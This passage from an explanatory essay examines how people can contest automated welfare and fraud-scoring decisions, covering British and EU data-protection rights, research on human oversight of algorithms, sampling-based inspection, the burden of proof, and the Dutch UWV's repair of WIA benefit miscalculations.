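Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been free to let software alone make significant decisions, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let her respond, provide human intervention if she asks, and let her contest the result.

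These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement". An organisation judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. Dana has a good argument that an official with forty files, who sees only a total and the word "high", is not meaningfully involved, but the agency will be the first to judge whether its own official was.

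Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has a separate exemption for cases very like Dana's. A public authority that uses a risk assessment system to detect fraudulent claims may withhold the classification it gave a person, to the extent that disclosure would stop the system from working effectively. Dana might therefore not even learn that she was classified as "high". The Austrian ruling also doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

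Her best route would probably be an ordinary benefits appeal. After asking the department to reconsider, she could go to an independent tribunal, which looks at the evidence afresh. The department normally has to supply all the relevant documents it holds, so she should see the wage record even if no one explains the score.

### What Dana would receive

| Law | What she can demand | From whom | What may stay hidden |
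|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for any decision | Her data, and correction of mistakes | Any body that holds them | The points and the threshold |
| GDPR, if Article 22 applies | Also an explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest | Whoever made the automated decision, including a scoring company | The full formula |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The agency | The formula, or everything if the score isn't AI |
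| US due process | Reasons, the evidence against her and a hearing | The agency | Why the software picked her |
| British law | Safeguards if no human was meaningfully involved, and an appeal in any case | The agency and the tribunal | Possibly even her risk category |

### Three reasons for secrecy

Companies and agencies usually defend secrecy by invoking trade secrets, the risk of gaming, or other people's privacy.

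EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A table that a welfare agency wrote for its own use has no obvious commercial value, whereas a credit agency's formula does because competitors could copy it. Even for such a formula, the GDPR's preamble states that trade secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

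Austrian law used to generally deny people access to information if it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that this was incompatible with the GDPR. An organisation that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

This stops a company from judging its own claim to secrecy, but it leaves the person arguing about a document she can't read. A judge reading Dana's file would not know that she had never worked at the restaurant it lists. One possible compromise comes from EU rules for lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, which let a court limit who sees a document but require that at least one person from each side and their lawyers can see it.

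The argument about gaming is stronger for a fraud check than for most other systems, but it depends on what exactly the agency discloses.

| What the agency discloses | Fault Dana could find | Use to someone planning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The earnings on her file | A namesake's wages | Little, since the tax office supplies them |
| The items that raised her score | A move that should have lapsed | Some, since a cheat might hide a move |
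| How it compares yearly with monthly earnings | Unlawful averaging | Little, once the agency applies the law correctly |
| The points and the threshold | Whether a correction changes the result | More, since they show which items to hide |

Dana could find the first three faults without the last row, and the agency could rerun her corrected file instead of disclosing the points. The agency has a fair case for keeping the exact points from the general public, but a much weaker one for hiding from Dana the wages it attributes to her. It could also wait until after the check to disclose her items. This would reduce the risk of gaming, though flagged people might still share what they learn.

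Other people's privacy complicates disclosure in both the Austrian case and Dana's. The list of comparable scores that the expert wanted for CK would have contained information about strangers. Removing their names might not protect them if someone could recognise them from their age and address. As with trade secrets, the Court said that the authority or court sees the information first and may order full or partial disclosure.

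In Dana's file, the record that proves the mistake belongs to another woman. If the agency withholds it under privacy law because it shows that woman's earnings, the error will stay hidden. The agency could instead ask Dana whether she has ever worked for the employer named in the record, and compare the two women's dates of birth or tax numbers itself. This would reveal a little about the other woman, but much less than a copy of her payslips would.

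### How much of the evidence the GDPR provides

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: wrong inputs, overlooked facts and conflicting results from equally good models. The legal basis is much firmer for some than for others.

Legal rights are strongest for wrong inputs, because people can ask for their data and demand corrections even when an official made the decision. The right to what-if access, which would show whether a correction changes the result, is less certain. Freiesleben and colleagues see it as part of a broad right to explanation. The Austrian ruling supports them in part, because under it, information about how different data would change a result can be a suitable explanation. But an organisation could provide that information in a letter, and the ruling doesn't give people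 a right to run their own queries on the model.

The right to express one's view in Article 22 supports a right to submit overlooked facts, such as the fire that forced Dana to move. That right would make little sense if the reviewer could refuse to read them, as the South African appeal rules required reviewers to do. The agency may still keep the 20 points after considering the fire, but the person who intervenes must have the power to depart from the score.

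The claim about conflicting models seems weakest to me. Freiesleben and colleagues rely partly on the GDPR's preamble, which calls for suitable statistical procedures and measures to reduce errors. A preamble guides interpretation but doesn't create a right by itself. In SCHUFA, the Court gave this passage more force by using it to list what an authorising law must require. But a duty to use sound statistics doesn't require an organisation to train a hundred alternative models and report their results to each applicant. The Austrian ruling concerns the procedure an organisation actually applied, which doesn't include the alternative models.

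Freiesleben and colleagues anticipate the objection that all this would be expensive and might reveal company secrets. They reply that without such evidence the right to contest could become meaningless, and that an organisation unable to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. This reply is persuasive for personal data and new facts, which an agency needs anyway to decide correctly. It is less persuasive for rival models, because Dana's score did not come from a training run that could be repeated.

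## Remedies that do not require the person to see the factors

A right to reasons helps Dana only if she asks for them, understands the answer and acts in time. An agency can also search for its own errors, or let outsiders search, before she knows there is anything to contest. The most common way is to have an official review the software's output before a decision is made.

### Why reviewers miss errors

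*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, and others require that officials keep their discretion or provide "meaningful" oversight. Green objects to all of them on the grounds that people are bad at overseeing algorithms.

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to check less carefully once a machine has given an answer. It can lead an official to act on a wrong output, as when Dana's official stops her supplement because the screen shows "high", or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually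 were.

People also reject good advice. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which pushed up detention rates. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. It found that 3.9% of the cadets and 9.0% of the public followed incorrect advice, but about 45% of each group disregarded correct advice. So an agency can't fix human review by telling officials to disagree more often. If officials overturned a fifth of the 6,500 flags in the earlier example at random, they would clear 980 honest people and 320 who were not entitled to the money. Three in four of the remaining flags would still be wrong.

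Green also objects that oversight rules make flawed systems look safe. An agency can defend a bad score by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns of an "illusion of control" and of overseers becoming scapegoats. Reclassering Nederland, the Dutch probation service, says on its page in the Dutch Algorithm Register that decisions always rest with the professional. That does not protect against a fault the professional cannot see, such as OxRec's swapped formulas.

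### Evidence that review can work

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine used online crowd workers, who try to finish many tasks quickly and had no particular knowledge of what they were asked to do, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that didn't find the bias all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Studies that did find it among such experts found a much weaker effect. But there are few studies of such experts, and expertise is of limited help to an official who has forty files a day and twelve minutes for each.

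A large field experiment gives more direct support for human review. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied child protection workers in an American county, who meet in teams of about five and have a few minutes to decide whether to investigate a report of suspected abuse. For a random subset of the 4,681 reports in the trial, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated, from past records, the risk that the authorities would take the child into foster care within two years.

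Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, although the teams didn't investigate more families overall. Investigations of high-scoring children didn't increase either, so the teams weren't simply following the score. Their notes suggest that the score let them concentrate more on the current allegation and on what had changed in the family.

This shows that officials with a score can do better than officials without one. Green questions whether officials catch the score's mistakes, and testing that would require another group of cases decided by software alone. Grimon and Mills could not include such a group for legal and practical reasons. They estimate that the teams would have outperformed the software, but that estimate depends on modelling. The trial also measured what happened to the children, not how many misleading scores the teams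 corrected.

The teams had advantages that Dana's official lacks. They knew what information the score used and what the caller had just reported, which the score did not include, and they discussed each case together. Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it, and this trial is the kind of evidence he asks for.

Even good conditions may not be enough if the software does the whole analysis. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, argues that a person can oversee a narrow tool by asking whether its output makes sense in a wider context. A general-purpose model that reads the file and draws the conclusions replaces the reviewer's analysis, so a proper check uses up the time the model was supposed to save. Dana's agency would face a similar trade-off. At twelve minutes a file, reviewing its 6,500 flags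 would take 1,300 hours, less than a year's work for one official. At an hour a file, it would take about four officials a year.

An agency can measure how often its reviewers notice errors. It could take 100 closed cases whose facts it has established, change the names, add wrong flags to some of them and mix them into the reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers stop payment in 70 of every 100 wrongly flagged cases, they are catching only 30% of these errors. No real claimant would lose money in the test.

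### What an inspector needs

Green proposes moving most of the responsibility from the individual official to the institution. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, including evidence for any human oversight it relies on, and could not start using it until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This might have stopped Robodebt, whose central rule was unlawful from the start. Approval beforehand would not catch faults that appear later, or software that departs from the approved design, as OxRec's did. Somebody has to inspect the system in use to find those.

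An inspector can examine the agency's system without Dana's help, but different materials reveal different faults.

| What the inspector gets | What it could reveal in Dana's case | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule, to compare with the law | The averaging of yearly earnings | Code that departs from the rule |
| The code, or a copy of the system to run test cases on | Points for a move that should have lapsed | A stranger's wages |
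| A random sample of decisions, with the facts established afresh | A stranger's wages, if such mix-ups are common | Rare faults |
| Results for men and women | The effect of counting maternity leave | Faults that affect both equally |

The test cases can be simple. An inspector might invent two claimants who are identical except that one moved eleven months ago and the other thirteen. If both get 20 points, the date comparison is wrong. The fire that forced Dana to move would not appear in any of these materials, so the inspector would have to talk to some of the claimants in the sample.

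Public registers reveal much less. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines the register of an unnamed Dutch city. The register lists 18 systems in use, including Avola, which applies the written welfare rules to help caseworkers decide who is eligible. Avola's entry describes the data the system uses, the legal articles behind it, the caseworker's role and how to complain, and mentions that the city has assessed the risks to privacy and fundamental rights.

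A reader of the entry learns that Avola exists and what it is for, but not how often its results are wrong. The researchers asked eight people from the city, civil society groups and municipal ombudsmen's offices to map the system around it. They identified hazards that the entry alone would not have revealed, including worsening performance and people being unable to contest a wrongful decision. An exercise with eight people can't show how common these problems are, and it identified possible faults rather than ones that had occurred.

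Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. de Troya and colleagues report that critics want registers to serve watchdogs and oversight bodies, which can make more use of technical detail than most citizens can. A register may also have a "disciplinary effect", a phrase they borrow from another researcher, because an agency has to list its systems and consider their risks before it can publish anything. An entry would be more useful if it also gave the date of the last inspection, the number of decisions rechecked and the number found wrong.

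Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, imagines a new Australian scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, and asks whether the reforms made since Robodebt would expose it. He concludes that its workings would remain secret. Robodebt ended because of a point of law, so a scheme that was lawful but factually wrong might last longer.

### A clean sample of 300

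Suppose an inspector draws 300 of Dana's agency's decisions at random, establishes the facts in each and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is:

chance of no errors in 300 decisions = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

| True error rate | Chance that all 300 are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

An inspector who checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If 1% or more of all decisions were wrong, fewer than one such sample in twenty would contain no errors. Dividing three by the sample size gives the approximate limit for other samples, so an inspector who wants to show that the error rate is below 0.1% needs to check about 3,000 decisions and find no errors.

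Even a 1% error rate would affect 1,000 people if the agency makes 100,000 decisions. A sample with no errors also reveals little about small groups. If 3% of claimants have a foreign employer, a sample of 300 will include about nine of them, and nine correct decisions rule out only error rates above roughly 28%. An inspector worried about that group needs to sample it separately.

The result also depends on how well the inspector rechecks each file. If the inspector notices half the errors, a clean sample shows only that the error rate is below about 2%. An inspector who reruns the software on the same tax records will never notice the stranger's wages, however large the sample is.

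Appealed decisions cannot replace a random sample of decisions, because people appeal over what they can see. Suppose an agency miscalculates 1,000 of 10,000 benefits in a way that claimants can't detect. Another 300 people appeal because they disagree with a doctor's assessment, and all of them lose. The appeals reveal no errors, although 10% of the agency's benefits are wrong.

Something similar happened at UWV, the Dutch agency that pays benefits to employees who lose their jobs or become too ill to work. Errors in its disability benefit, the WIA, rose sharply from 2020, but objections did not. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Fouten bij WIA-uitkeringen* (2025), the full report of the Netherlands Court of Audit, explains that people usually objected to UWV's assessment of how disabled they were, not to the amount, which they could hardly check because the rules were so complicated. UWV's staff also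 didn't notice that they were making more mistakes.

UWV's own quality checks did find the increase, even though it cut them back during the pandemic so that the people who did the checking could help with assessments:

| Year | Assessments checked | Found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,376 | 5% |
| 2020 | 723 | 31% |
| 2021 | 183 | 29% |
| 2022 | 240 | 34% |
| 2023 | 114 | 23% |
| 2024 | 132 | 14% |

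The Court of Audit warns against comparing the years, because UWV changed how it selected the files and who checked them. The small samples were a lesser problem. In a random sample of 240, an error rate of 34% would put the true rate between about 28% and 40%, far above UWV's limit of 5%. Even with a less careful selection, the result was a good reason to draw a proper sample at once. UWV's financial controllers raised concerns repeatedly from 2020, but managers were preoccupied with waiting lists. The minister and the board also took comfort from a different measure, by which nearly all payments appeared lawful. Little changed until the press reported the errors in June 2024.

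### Who bears the loss during a dispute

Even a well-inspected agency will sometimes accuse the wrong person. Who then loses money depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agency demands 2,000 from each of the 6,500 people it flagged, 4,900 of whom are honest. If they have to prove their innocence and a fifth of the honest ones can't, 980 people wrongly repay a total of 1.96 million, which would appear in the agency's accounts as money recovered from fraud.

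If the agency has to prove its case, it must ask employers what people earned each month. At 150 a file, that costs 975,000. If it still fails to prove a tenth of the 1,600 real overpayments, it loses another 320,000. Putting the burden of proof on the agency protects honest people who have lost their payslips, but also 160 people who should have repaid. The agency could cut the cost by pursuing only the larger discrepancies.

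Placing the burden of proof on the agency achieves little if weak evidence is enough to meet it. Carney points out that Robodebt reversed the burden of proof and also failed to apply the correct standard of proof. If a yearly total from the tax office counted as proof, Dana would still lose because of her uneven earnings or a stranger's wages. The rule also needs enforcement, since Robodebt continued after several tribunal rulings against averaging.

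Continuing payment during a dispute protects people who can't wait for the result. Suppose the supplement is 400 a month, everyone flagged disputes the decision and each dispute takes three months. If the agency stops paying, 4,900 honest people go without a total of 5.88 million while they wait, which it owes them either way. If it keeps paying, 1.92 million goes to people who aren't entitled to it, and the agency may recover some of that later. The argument for continuing payment weakens as the flags become more accurate. Both sums grow with the length of the disputes, so the agency can reduce them by deciding faster.

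Continued payment is also a risk for claimants, because someone who loses after a year may owe a year's benefit. The Netherlands has dealt with a related problem for people waiting for a first WIA decision. They can get an advance, which they don't have to repay if UWV then decides they are entitled to less or nothing. In March 2026 the government sent the Council of State a bill to put this temporary policy into law, according to Rijksoverheid's *Advies bedrijfsarts wordt leidend bij re-integratietoets zieke werknemer* (2026). The disability insurance fund pays for the advances that people keep.

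That cost could grow. By the end of March 2026, more than 11,000 people had waited over six months for a decision, the social affairs minister told parliament in *Voortgangsbrief mismatch sociaal-medisch beoordelen, hersteloperatie en kwaliteitsverbeteringen UWV* (Ministerie van SZW, 2026). UWV expects a backlog of 100,000 to 150,000 by 2030.

### Repairing old decisions at UWV

An agency that finds one wrong decision has to decide what to do about others like it. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that an impartial review should lead to remedies that correct both the individual result and the rule behind it. Carney thinks Australia's reforms have restored adequate routes for individual complaints but neglected harm that affects many people at once. UWV's experience shows how hard such harm can be to repair, even when the government admits the errors and agrees to pay.

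UWV made errors in calculating benefits, none of them produced by an opaque model. Staff worked with more than ten computer systems, some of them outdated. They retyped data from one system to another and did some calculations in homemade spreadsheets. During the pandemic they also had less training and less help from colleagues. Many errors concerned the "daily wage", the measure of earlier earnings that determines the benefit amount.

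The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in December 2025 that about 32,770 people had probably received the wrong benefit amount between 2020 and 2024, or 13% of roughly 252,000 new benefits. At least 16,385 people received too little, by an average of €2,745 before tax over the whole period, and some lost about €25,000. The Court also estimates that mistakes in another calculation left 400 people without a benefit they were entitled to and gave one to 1,600 people who were not entitled to it.

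UWV lacked the staff to check all 252,000 benefits for every kind of error, so it used an analysis of where mistakes were most likely to choose 43,000 to recheck for daily-wage errors. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but errors remain wherever the analysis is wrong. By July 2025, UWV had told nearly all of another 173,000 people that it had no reason to suspect a mistake in their benefit, according to Rijksoverheid's *Definitief geen terugvorderingen bij het herstellen van de WIA-fouten* (2025).

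In September 2026, UWV (2026) announced that improved criteria had raised the number of benefits with possible errors to 73,000. It had already cleared about 21,000 of them and expected to check the other 52,000 by hand. Around 13,000 people had wrongly been told that their benefit needed no check. UWV could have tested its selection by rechecking a random sample of the benefits it meant to leave alone. If 2% of those benefits contained a mistake, a sample of 300 would almost certainly have included at least one.

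The repair is also slow. UWV was examining the first files in June 2026 and planned to start paying people that autumn, more than two years after the errors became public. The minister hoped to finish in 2027, but he set that target before UWV widened the selection. Staff would have to check nearly 160 benefits every working day to complete 52,000 between September 2026 and the end of 2027.

Correcting a benefit can cause new problems, because a large back payment counts as income and may reduce a person's housing or healthcare allowance. The government therefore arranged compensation that does not count as income. It also decided not to reclaim money from people whom UWV had overpaid, which spares them a debt for UWV's mistake and means that nobody has to fear being rechecked.

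Some errors will remain even if everything goes to plan. The daily-wage error rate fell to 3.0% in 2025, below the roughly 5% of the years before 2020, so the minister decided not to extend the main correction to other years. If UWV grants about 69,000 new benefits a year, as it did in 2024, a 3% error rate means around 2,000 wrong amounts a year. Similar problems may exist elsewhere in the agency. ANP's *Ministerie*, a news agency report from April 2026, describes a check of unemployment benefits that found errors in 11% of files, although some may be departures from the staff handbook that didn't affect payments.

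A single fault in software can be easier to repair than thousands of different mistakes by staff. Australia could cancel every debt based on averaging without reopening each person's file, and an agency that has kept its inputs can run them through a corrected formula. UWV, by contrast, has to find out what went wrong in each case. Automation has also prevented some of UWV's errors. Until August 2025, staff made mistakes in 4.4% of cases that involved a period without wages, and the minister says such mistakes have been very rare since software took over that step.

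The Court of Audit thinks better management will not be enough while the rules are so complicated, and it wants the government to simplify them sooner. It also recommends giving claimants a way to check whether their benefit is at least plausible. Most people would need only their old payslips and a clear statement of the earnings UWV used.
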